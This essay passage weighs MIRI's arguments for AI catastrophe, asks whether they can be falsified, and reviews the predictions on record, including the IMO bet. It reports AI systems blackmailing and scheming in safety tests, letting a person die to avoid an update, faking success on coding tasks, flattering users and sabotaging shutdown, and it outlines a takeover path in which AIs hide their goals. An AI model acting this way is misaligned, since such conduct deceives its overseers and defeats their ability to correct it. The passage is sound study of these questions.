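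Another commenter posted a simplified version that GPT-4 had written for schoolchildren. In it, an AI that doesn't value human survival "might want to harm us", and early AI "might be powerful enough" to do so. This version keeps most of the argument, but it replaces "strong default" with "might", so its premises support only a possible disaster. Caplan had made a similar complaint in 2016 about Yudkowsky's word "possibility".

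### What the versions have in common

| Claim | MIRI, 2013 | Yudkowsky, 2016 | Bensinger, April 2023 | Bensinger, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs won't share human values by default | Orthogonality, complexity | Statement 1 | Reasons 3 and 4 | Premise 2 |
| Most goals make a powerful AI dangerous | Convergent goals | Statement 2 | Reason 2 | Premise 1 |
| AI will quickly become far more able than people | Intelligence explosion | Statement 3 | Reason 1 | Premise 3 |
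| Alignment is technically hard | Second lemma | Reasons A to C | Reasons 6, 7, 9 and 10 | Premises 1 and 2 |
| People won't respond well enough in time | A warning about careless projects | Reason D | Reason 8 | Premise 5 |
| Nearly right values aren't enough | Fragility | Not stated | Not stated | Supporting argument only |
| AGI may come within decades | Not stated | Not stated | Reason 5 | Background to premise 5 |

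The first four claims appear in every version, though the fourth began as a conclusion. The fragility of value almost disappears. In 2013 MIRI worried that an AI with nearly the right values would still waste the future. By 2023 Bensinger's premise was that early AGIs won't value human survival at all, which is a much cruder failure. He says he chose survival partly because ordinary people can see at once why losing it would be bad. Showing that AIs can learn complicated human values wouldn't refute him, because he thinks it is far easier to get an AI that understands those values than one that acts on them.

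Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps most of the recurring claims. The conditional claim in its title doesn't depend on when anyone builds superhuman AI, so the book's thesis doesn't need Bensinger's fifth reason. The human response becomes a question of policy, because the treaty they propose is meant to keep anyone from building it. Two of the book's main comparisons, with space probes and computer security, go back to the Neptune probe and the codes of 2016. In the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections one at a time.

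Two outsiders arrived at related premises. Kraus's three unsettled questions about the book correspond roughly to the third, fourth and fifth rows of the table. Erhardt wrote 16 numbered steps in an attempt to give Chalmers the few points that really matter. He argued that most possible goals are hostile to human values and that developers use an unreliable process to choose one, so they will most likely choose a hostile goal. His evidence of unreliability is that natural selection gave humans various substitutes for its goal, which he notes may be an argument from analogy. He assumes a powerful AI from the start and has no premise about whether people will change their methods in time, so he leaves out two of the claims that critics dispute most often.

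MIRI's versions contain those claims, but with less support than the others. Caplan accepted that AIs aren't nice by default and that they can hurt people without hating them, the two claims every version states most clearly. He denied the one about sudden gains in ability. Christiano's and Karnofsky's questions, and most of the DeepMind team's, were also about how AI will progress and how people will cope. Bensinger thinks the case rests mostly on how hard and strange the problems are, "not on strong claims about society". He suspects that MIRI is more pessimistic than others about governments mainly because it expects rapid gains. If so, a critic who wants to change MIRI's view of governments should start with premise 3 rather than premise 5.

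In practice, then, MIRI's writers reject decomposition less completely than their general remarks suggest. They list premises when asked, divide them further when someone objects, and sometimes name what would change their minds. None of the four versions in the table gives a probability for any premise, and none is MIRI's official statement of the case for near-certain ruin. Bensinger published his reply to Chalmers without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it, and warned that Yudkowsky and Soares might not. A critic who refutes one of Bensinger's premises has therefore refuted his argument, but not necessarily Yudkowsky's.

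## The charge that the view cannot be falsified

Some critics think MIRI's writers are as unmoved by contrary evidence as they are by a refuted premise. These critics complain that the view is unfalsifiable because the pessimists call anything AI systems do compatible with ruin. People use "unfalsifiable" in at least three ways, and a view can be unfalsifiable in one sense but not in another.

### Three standards

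The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the sun, so astronomers could have refuted it by measuring a different amount during an eclipse. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, using the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Because Adler's theory could explain either act equally well, neither act is evidence for it.

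A comparative standard compares two theories by looking for an observation on which their predictions differ. MIRI's writers can hardly reject it, since Yudkowsky has advocated it for years. LessWrong's *Empiricism* page quotes his example of two people who argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One says yes because the air vibrates, and the other says no because no brain processes the vibrations, but both expect the same things to happen in the forest. His advice is "Always know which difference of experience you argue about."

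Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science writing around 1970, thought scientists were right not to drop a good theory at its first failure. In his account, researchers protect a core of claims and revise the supporting assumptions whenever a prediction fails, and the revisions should be judged by whether they lead to new discoveries. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune close to where they had calculated. They later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the oddity without it. Both revisions protected Newton's theory, but only the first led to a discovery. Lakatos called a line of research degenerating when its revisions only explain surprises after they happen.

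### Claims that face tests together

A defender of a holistic view can appeal to a point that the physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906 and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended in 1951. A single hypothesis rarely implies any observation by itself. Astronomers could predict the position of Uranus from Newton's laws only by also assuming how many planets there were and how heavy they were. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

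Item 22 on Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, that intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't, does not by itself imply anything about how current chatbots will behave. A prediction requires a further assumption, such as that these chatbots already have enough of that core for it to show. If the prediction fails, Yudkowsky may reasonably blame the assumption. Critics often demand an observation that would refute item 22 by itself, but most claims in physics couldn't meet that demand either.

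Still, the blame can't all go to the assumption. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a core claim and 60% sure of a supporting assumption, and that the two are independent. If both are true, a certain observation can't occur, and otherwise it has an even chance of occurring. Then it occurs. The probability of the core claim falls to

0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.18 + 0.12) ≈ 0.48,

and that of the assumption falls to about 0.31. Someone who had started out 95% sure of the core claim would still be 88% sure of it, but would have to cut the assumption from 60% to 7%. That is a legitimate way to reason, and it has a price. A pessimist who concludes that present chatbots reveal almost nothing about powerful minds can no longer cite the misbehaviour of chatbots as evidence about powerful minds.

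The appeal to bundles also works less well the more unified a view is. Newton's defenders could revise their count of the planets without changing the law of gravity, because these were separate claims. Someone who says that all the items on a list are true or false together cannot give up one of them to save the rest.

### Barnett's comment and the thread under it

Matthew Barnett, who had earlier disputed the lethality list's assumptions about raw intelligence, commented on MIRI's 2024 announcement of its communication strategy. He believed several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless there was a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He found their arguments hard to answer precisely because they relied on analogies and informal claims. He also said that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before doom,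 which made their theories look unfalsifiable.

Barnett then wrote out the case as he understood it. In it, somebody builds an AGI that is a single agent with its own long-term values. It rapidly becomes powerful enough to do almost anything. Its values have practically nothing to do with those its developers tried to instil, so it kills everyone. Barnett argued that a model of the world good enough to justify high confidence in all this should also yield new predictions about the years beforehand. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that end points are easier to predict than the path to them, which Barnett called a cop-out.

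In much of the thread, people trade examples about predicting end points. One defender pointed out that people can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. An objector replied that anyone who forecasts the climate of 2100 also has forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then, even if she can't say what colour it is.

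The defender had better examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is practically certain to decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. These examples show that an end point is sometimes much easier to predict than the path to it, but not that this is true of AI. Physicists know the atom's half-life because they have watched enormous numbers of similar atoms, and Stockfish has a long record of winning. Barnett made much the same reply to the defender's example of chemical reactions, where chemists have strong evidence that the mixture will settle into a particular final state. About chess, he asked why people and an AGI should be playing a game that one side must lose, why all the humans should count as one player and all the AIs as the other, and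 whether "winning" meant getting more resources or killing everybody.

Another participant raised a problem for anyone who says that present evidence has no bearing on the theory. MIRI's writers seem to have grown more confident over the years. If evidence caused this, they must have seen something that was more likely if they were right than if they were wrong, and the opposite observation would have made them less confident, so the view was testable all along. Someone who had himself become more pessimistic replied that people can also learn by thinking, as a mathematician does from one day to the next. He added that evidence had in fact changed his mind, mostly evidence of how badly other people reasoned about alignment, and he was willing to predict that there would continue to be no clear theory of it. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but bad reasoning by researchers is evidence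 about whether people will solve the problem, and only weak evidence about what powerful AIs will want.

### The 2025 essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same charge at greater length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work with AI, and they open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their business would presumably suffer if governments adopted the ban that MIRI wants. This is a reason to check their examples, which anyone can do, but it has no bearing on whether their arguments are sound.

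They take Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case, and complain that it doesn't lay out its premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute. In the chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented AI called Mink, with practically no research on real systems. They don't demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence, but they say a theory about deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it makes testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence.

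Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. They say the two men didn't foresee today's language models, or how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, yet have always maintained that their theories were compatible with what happened. Barnett and colleagues don't decide whether the pair reinterpret old claims or made claims too vague to conflict with anything. The difference matters because vague claims fail Popper's test from the start, whereas whether claims that were once definite and later changed fail Lakatos's test depends on what the changes produced.

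Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendly words are weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues reply in their essay that anyone's good behaviour could be explained away like this. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, she may be generous or she may be planning to poison everyone, but the second idea is implausible without particular evidence of a plot.

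The comparison leaves out that the AI was trained for months to be friendly, through reward and correction, whereas nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies. People also know a great deal about colleagues in general. However, the essay is right that if friendliness would appear whatever the AI's motives were, observing it does not change the probability of bad motives. The pessimist therefore needs a separate reason to start with a high probability.

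For Yudkowsky and Soares, much of that reason is the comparison with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection could only alter genes, whereas developers directly adjust every connection in an AI's network. They think this is closer to bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. In a later discussion of the essay, a reader replied that those adjustments all follow from a simple scoring rule that would easily fit into DNA, so developers have much less fine control than the essay suggests.

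### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Both sides cite the same list of six incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares give it in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness in ordinary conditions would both behave well most of the time, so people have to look at the unusual cases to tell them apart. They say the six cases look just as the theory of "alien drives" predicts, and quite unlike what the theory that AIs are easy to make nice predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, so the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead.

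The critics point out that Hitler was a real person, but otherwise they don't discuss the incidents individually. Yudkowsky and Soares don't either when they argue that the drives are alien. The last two columns of the table therefore give readings that each side could offer.

| What the AI did | Circumstances | Human reading | Alien reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed and tried to write self-spreading malware | Safety tests, with the worst conduct from an early version | People who fear for their position lie and threaten | Its developers never meant it to prize its own survival |
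| Nine of ten models chose to let a person die, or acted out doing so, to avoid an update | A scenario that Anthropic invented | People kill in self-defence | No person has ever faced an update |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked success on coding tasks | Testing and ordinary use | Students and employees cheat | It gained nothing that a person would want |
| Grok expressed Nazi views and called itself "MechaHitler" | Public conversations | Hitler and his followers were human | Hardly anyone would adopt that role on so little encouragement |
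| ChatGPT flattered its users to excess | After an update | People flatter | A human flatterer usually wants something in return |
| Chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases with psychosis or suicide | Conversations with the public | Cult leaders do the same | When asked, the same chatbots call this harmful |

Every row fits both readings, which is as much a problem for Barnett and colleagues as for Yudkowsky and Soares. Humans have done nearly every bad thing that an AI trained on human writing is likely to do, so "human drives" would have explained almost any list. Popper criticized Adler's psychology for the same reason, that it could explain any human behavior.

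The circumstances of some cases also limit what they can show. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement, from the time of its tests in 2025, that it knew of no such misconduct in real use. He also quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who said the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results vivid enough to make the risk real to policymakers who had never thought about it (Willison (2026)). A scenario built for this purpose can show that an AI is capable of blackmail, but it is little evidence of how often blackmail would happen outside such scenarios.

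Evidence about where a behaviour came from could separate the two theories better than the six observations do. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes Opus 4's blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This diagnosis gives some support to both theories. The model had copied a character from human writing, which fits the theory of human drives. But the character is a machine that people had imagined as menacing, and Anthropic had not intended to teach it, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares were claiming. Testing the diagnosis would be more informative. If the text caused the behaviour, training on different text should remove it, even in situations unlike any that the developers trained for. If blackmail disappears from the familiar tests but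 something similar turns up elsewhere, the theory of alien drives gains support.

Behaviour with no human precedent would also help. The supplement gives several examples besides the six. Conversations between AIs drift into gibberish, GPT-5 writes awful prose that other models admire, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph, adds that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got its users to post about it on Reddit. "Human drives" explain this behaviour much less well than they explain flattery or cheating. These examples are weaker evidence of danger, though, because an AI can be very odd without wanting anything that would harm people.

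The most relevant evidence would be how severe misconduct in unfamiliar situations changes as AIs become more capable. Barnett and colleagues say that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that no company has managed to stop users from "jailbreaking" its models, or finding text that makes them ignore their rules. Barnett and colleagues don't think this matters much, since nobody has to put a superintelligence where people can choose inputs to trip it up. The two sides could agree beforehand to exclude jailbreaks and count serious misconduct in new but ordinary settings. A continued fall with each generation would favour the essay, while misconduct that kept coming back in new forms would favour the book.

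Even clear evidence that AIs have human drives would not settle whether they would bring ruin. In January 2026, a reader reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter called alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, having different wishes from everybody else. Another participant answered that other people's arguments for doom might do without alien preferences, but Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument depends on them. S.K. remarks, much as the first commenter did, that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that harmful behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people, and that since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more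 intelligent, they should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

Critics may still feel that the book applies a double standard by counting bad behaviour as evidence and discounting good behaviour. Discounting good behaviour is partly justified, because both theories predict polite chatbots in ordinary use. But behaviour in unusual cases has to count in both directions. Suppose that serious trouble in such cases has a probability of 95% if AIs have alien drives and 30% if they are easy to make nice. Finding trouble then multiplies the odds of alien drives by about three, and finding none after an equally thorough search would divide them by 14. Whatever the exact figures, anyone who cites the six cases as evidence for alien drives has to accept that finding no trouble would have been evidence against them.

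Yudkowsky and Soares may not accept the commitment. One commenter on the essay was fairly sure that they would be just as pessimistic if none of the six cases had happened. In the supplement, the two warn against confidently assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence, since a new kind of AI might replace language models or AIs might redesign themselves. If the lessons don't carry over, the six cases illustrate the argument but don't support it.

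### Whether the charge applies to both sides

In the thread under Barnett's 2024 comment, a forecaster who regards his views as a less extreme form of MIRI's argued that one cannot call a theory unfalsifiable in isolation. He thought the word should mean that two theories make the same predictions, in which case both are equally hard to test. On this argument, if the theory of doom and its rivals make the same predictions until it is too late, that is unfortunate for everybody, but it isn't a reason to believe the rivals.

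Another participant objected with the example of two claims, that Jesus will come again and that he won't. If he came tomorrow, the second claim would be refuted, but if he didn't, neither would be. The forecaster replied that a believer must give some small probability to his coming tomorrow, so each day he doesn't come counts slightly against the belief.

They were using different standards, and each was right by his own. By Popper's standard, the two religious claims do differ, because only one of them rules out something that could happen tomorrow. By the comparative standard, the evidence builds up slowly. If believers give the event a 1% chance each year, a century without it cuts the odds that they are right to 37% of what they were. But this works only for believers who have committed to a rate. If they say only that the event will happen some day, their odds don't fall, however long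 it fails to happen.

For AI, the comparison depends on which claim is at issue. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional claim, so years in which nobody builds superintelligence are no evidence against it, or for the opposite claim that superintelligence would turn out well. The forecaster is correct about this. The passage of time is evidence only against predictions with dates, such as Soares's view that humanity probably has less than ten years.

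He also explained why the charge annoyed him. By his account, MIRI had said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while other people said that it wasn't coming and wouldn't kill everyone if it did. When the evidence forced those people to accept the first claim, they called the second unfalsifiable. This is a caricature, as he would probably admit, but he has a fair point that people who turned out to be right about one surprising thing deserve a better hearing on the next.

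However, MIRI's writers deserve credit only for predictions that distinguished them from their critics. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion denied that MIRI deserved credit for foreseeing how today's AIs would misbehave, because researchers knew about AIs that exploit their rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a target and forgot to penalise it for riding away. When language models fake their test results, this confirms an expectation that MIRI shares with its critics. Barnett and colleagues themselves name this kind of cheating among the most plausible risks from future AI.

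### Why weak systems might show nothing

Yudkowsky gave his own answer as a parable in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (March 2024). A spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated urges people to invest because everyone who has withdrawn after two years has got back 144% of what they put in. An Epistemologist warns that the owner may be paying early investors with later investors' money. The spokesman calls this mere theory and says his own forecast is purely empirical. The Epistemologist replies that predicting future payments from past ones requires some theory, and that the past payments fit an honest owner and a swindler equally well.

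The spokesman then asks whether the Epistemologist is certain that the company will fail within two years. He isn't, so the spokesman calls the warning unfalsifiable. The Epistemologist replies that a single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, and that it would be silly to conclude from this that every coin in the street always lands heads.

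This is a sound argument against treating Popper's standard as the only one, but it is less help to a pessimist who won't give numbers. The fair-coin theory is easy to test against the always-heads theory because it assigns an exact probability to each result. Ten heads in a row would favour always-heads by 1,024 to 1. The swindle theory can be tested in the same way, since the Epistemologist suggests a 50% chance of collapse within two years. If an honest company would always pay, each further two years of payments doubles the odds that the owner is honest, and six years multiplies them by eight. Yudkowsky dislikes made-up probabilities, but his Epistemologist needs one to have a theory that the evidence can count against.

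Later in the parable, Yudkowsky explains why AIs could look safe until it was too late. He describes five stages, and calls them oversimplified:

1. AIs aren't clever enough to consider wiping people out, so there is little behind their good behaviour.
2. Wild and rather stupid AIs talk openly about harming humanity, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did, and companies train them not to.
3. AIs have more coherent goals, but developers may still be able to train some of the bad ones away.
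4. AIs are clever enough to hide their goals and show developers what they want to see.
5. AIs work out that they would win, and kill everyone.

S.K. makes a similar point about the essay's remark that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. S.K. argues that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that tried would achieve nothing. The pessimists have the better argument here. Yudkowsky's theory doesn't imply that weak AIs will plot, so their failure to do so is no reassurance about more capable ones.

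But the five stages also imply a period when testing works. Hiding begins at stage four, so before then an AI's behaviour should reveal something about what training has done to it. Yudkowsky therefore can't dismiss all evidence from present systems unless he thinks they have already reached that stage. However, his story and the optimistic one predict the same broad pattern, in which AIs say alarming things for a while and then stop. To tell whether training has improved an AI or merely silenced it, researchers need evidence that the training didn't aim at, such as the system's internal workings or its behaviour when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

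A defender in the 2026 discussion argued that the case for AI risk has to rest on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that critics dismiss it as contrived when researchers do produce it in a laboratory. The defender is right that evidence isn't the only way to support a claim about the future. But while logic can show that an AI might deceive its trainers, it can't by itself show that one almost certainly will. Barnett made this distinction in 2024, when he accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, and objected only to the confidence.

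### What refusing to divide the view does

The view is falsifiable by Popper's standard, however its holders describe it. If somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and people are still alive long afterwards, Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. Nobody can run this test safely, but it can be stated without probabilities or premises.

The comparative standard is harder to meet because it depends on whether a test is available now. The bare conclusion implies nothing about today's systems, but parts of the case for it can. For example, item 23 holds that an AI which reasons about its goals will tend to resist being shut down. When Palisade Research reported that models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, it noted that researchers had long predicted this. Another researcher then investigated and concluded that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed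 to do. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the instructions are clearer, so people could gain or lose confidence in item 23 long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Someone who offers only the conclusion, and refuses to say what any part of the case implies about present systems, makes the view untestable in the way that matters most to critics. Calling the view a single picture doesn't make it untestable. Newton's theory was highly unified, and astronomers used it to make predictions every night. To make a unified view testable, its holders have to draw consequences from it and say how some observation would change their confidence in the whole. They don't have to give each part a separate probability.

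Lakatos's standard also requires that critics be able to tell the core of the view from the assumptions around it. A reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* complained on LessWrong that the book offered so many scenarios for extinction that ruling one out only made another appear, and that no amount of evidence could be enough. One reply was that aeroplanes can also crash in many ways, yet nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable. Another was that a critic can work through a list of scenarios until none is left. Both replies are good unless the view's defenders add a new scenario for each one a critic rules out, and only a list written beforehand can show whether they have.

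MIRI's writers have published such lists, including the 43 items and Bensinger's five premises, but they haven't marked which claims they would give up last. Yudkowsky could say, for example, that his picture depends on intelligence having a simple core but not on the order in which abilities appear. When events surprise him, critics could then check whether his revised picture makes predictions that succeed, as with Neptune, or fail, as with Vulcan.

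## What the pessimists predicted in advance

MIRI's writers have put some predictions on record. Most are about how fast AI will progress or how governments will behave. Very few are about what a capable AI will want, which is the part of the case critics most want to test.

### Ngo's request

Ngo asked for advance predictions in 2021, in his second conversation with Yudkowsky. He wanted evidence for expected utility theory, the mathematical idea behind Yudkowsky's picture of goal-directed minds. In this theory, an agent multiplies how much it wants each possible outcome of an action by how likely the action is to bring that outcome about, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Someone who wants a holiday twice as much as a new bicycle should prefer a 60% chance of the holiday to the certainty of the bicycle, because 0.6 × 2 is more than 1. Yudkowsky argues that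 an agent whose choices don't fit any such calculation will lose out. For example, if it prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap until it has the fruit it started with.

Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because humans evolved to run around the savanna but also went to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking what people had successfully predicted with the theory.

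Yudkowsky said new advance predictions are rare, because people have usually reached the same conclusions by common sense. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy sex. Yudkowsky thinks this is strong evidence for the theory even though everybody already knew it, because without evolution creatures might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

He is right that familiar facts can support a theory, since it doesn't matter when anyone learned them. But Ngo worried that people who already know a result can easily persuade themselves that their theory implies it. He said that people smarter than either man had badly misjudged how well their theories fitted the data. Advance predictions guard against this, because nobody can adjust a derivation to suit a result they haven't seen.

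Yudkowsky then predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves lots of novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures. He expected that, by default, it will roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources among competing plans. Researchers could test this by offering capable models many choices between gambles and checking whether one set of weights fits each model's choices. A clear failure would count against Yudkowsky's picture. A success would support the premise that capable AIs pursue goals consistently, but not that their goals will be bad for people, since an AI that loved humanity would also pass.

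Ngo again asked for successful predictions. Yudkowsky answered that people will want some things more than others, and that someone who finds a regulation stopping them from making money will look for a way round it. He said he derives his predictions of catastrophe from nothing more exotic than this. Ngo thought it would be very strange if a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can check yet had no new implications for things people can check.

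One reader of the conversation later tried to offer the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. The reader argued that, if the theory is right, a bacterium won't burn energy turning one nutrient into another and back again. More generally, biologists should be able to assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that loses value overall. An exception for which they could find no hidden purpose would cast serious doubt on the theory. The reader knew of no experiments that had tested this. This is a proper prediction, but it concerns bacteria, and the case for ruin needs the theory to hold for AIs, which are very different.

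Yudkowsky also addressed how confident to be without such successes. He argued that people have only two major examples of general problem-solvers, natural selection and humans, and have already seen what both did. People who decline to generalise from these still make forecasts, he said, so they must be relying on unstated theories. He would be very confident if he had a detailed formal theory that had made correct advance predictions. Without one, he says "it sure looks like X" and stays alert for a miracle.

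This is a sensible rule, but the 99.5% Yudkowsky later gave Kevin Roose looks more like the confidence he reserves for the formal theory. When Ngo asked him earlier in their conversation how likely a miracle was to save humanity, Yudkowsky said he probably wouldn't publish a number if he had one, then allowed that it was below 10%. He attributed much of this to how unprepared people were to take advantage of a miracle. If so, much of his confidence comes from a judgment about people, which a theory of goal-directed minds does little to support.

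Yudkowsky was more willing to make predictions about governments. He thought it more than 50% likely that any particular government, such as the American or British one, would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's view ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China on AI before it had caused any disasters, and Yudkowsky agreed. Critics can check both predictions, though the second requires a definition of "deep". The best example Yudkowsky could think of was the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders and both avoided steps towards nuclear war, but he thought even the direct line wasn't very deep cooperation.

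Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't forecast the severe lockdowns many countries imposed against COVID. When Ngo asked what could have led them to predict this, Yudkowsky said he hadn't even realised it was an option and had expected the virus to spread through everything. Governments had therefore surprised him by doing more than he thought possible, as well as less than they should have. This is a reason for him to be less sure how they will respond to AI.

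The success of GPT-3 was another surprise. Elsewhere in the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether it was evidence for Christiano's more gradual picture of AI progress. Yudkowsky thought it was some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it. Yudkowsky still doubted that a GPT with 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match humans.

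### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano once gave different probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils try to solve six very hard problems over two days. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms after an exchange between the two in November 2021. The AI had to be built before the contest and win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

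Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, and their probabilities determine how much each could win. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so an observer should double the odds that Yudkowsky's view was the better guide. If no AI won, Christiano would have given that outcome a probability of 0.92 and Yudkowsky 0.84, so the odds should move towards Christiano by only about 10%. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

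In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal result at the International Math Olympiad. Its researcher Alexander Wei said the model had worked under the same rules as the contestants, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), models from Google and OpenAI both solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. The problem they missed was much harder than anything an AI had yet solved, so the 2025 result also fits Christiano's low figure for the hardest problem.

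Even this bet had ambiguous terms. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that both men had at first spoken of the end of 2025. He wanted the question to be whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, because that was more precise. The ambiguity caused no lasting dispute. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

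Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought the event unlikely, and other people had thought it more likely than he did. One commenter on Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. Another had bet the market price down from 58% to 40%. The market was thin and behaved oddly at first, so its prices are weak evidence. But anyone who really believed 40% deserves two and a half times as much credit as Yudkowsky, and plenty of people who expected fast progress in AI don't expect it to kill everyone.

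Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

The second change bears on ruin, because several critics expect people to cope if AI improves gradually. Suppose that someone gives ruin a probability of 60% after a hard takeoff and 10% otherwise. (These numbers are invented.) Before the medal, that person's total would be

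0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, or 25%,

and afterwards

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, or 35%.

That would be a large change, but 35% is far from near-certainty. The medal also isn't evidence about the 60%, which depends on how hard alignment is. Christiano warned that the bet had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, partly because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Epoch AI thinks the result was weak evidence even about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

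Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better test. They wanted something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky said in a comment that he had offered several events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, which requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could be sure of winning only when the end was already close.

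Christiano could win that bet while there was still time to learn from it, though. If the economy doubled in four years with AIs doing much of the work and people still in control, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about the order of events, but he wouldn't have to give up his view of minds. Christiano remarked that such evidence usually leaves views of the world "modestly undermined" and seldom refutes them.

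### What MIRI had claimed about human values

The Olympiad bet at least had agreed terms. In another dispute, the two sides couldn't agree on whether MIRI had made the prediction at all. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 had shown part of the alignment problem to be easier than MIRI had said. His argument depends on separating three things:

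- An AI can understand what people value.
- People can get from it a usable statement of those values, one that tells them how good or bad an outcome is.
- The AI can care about those values and act on them.

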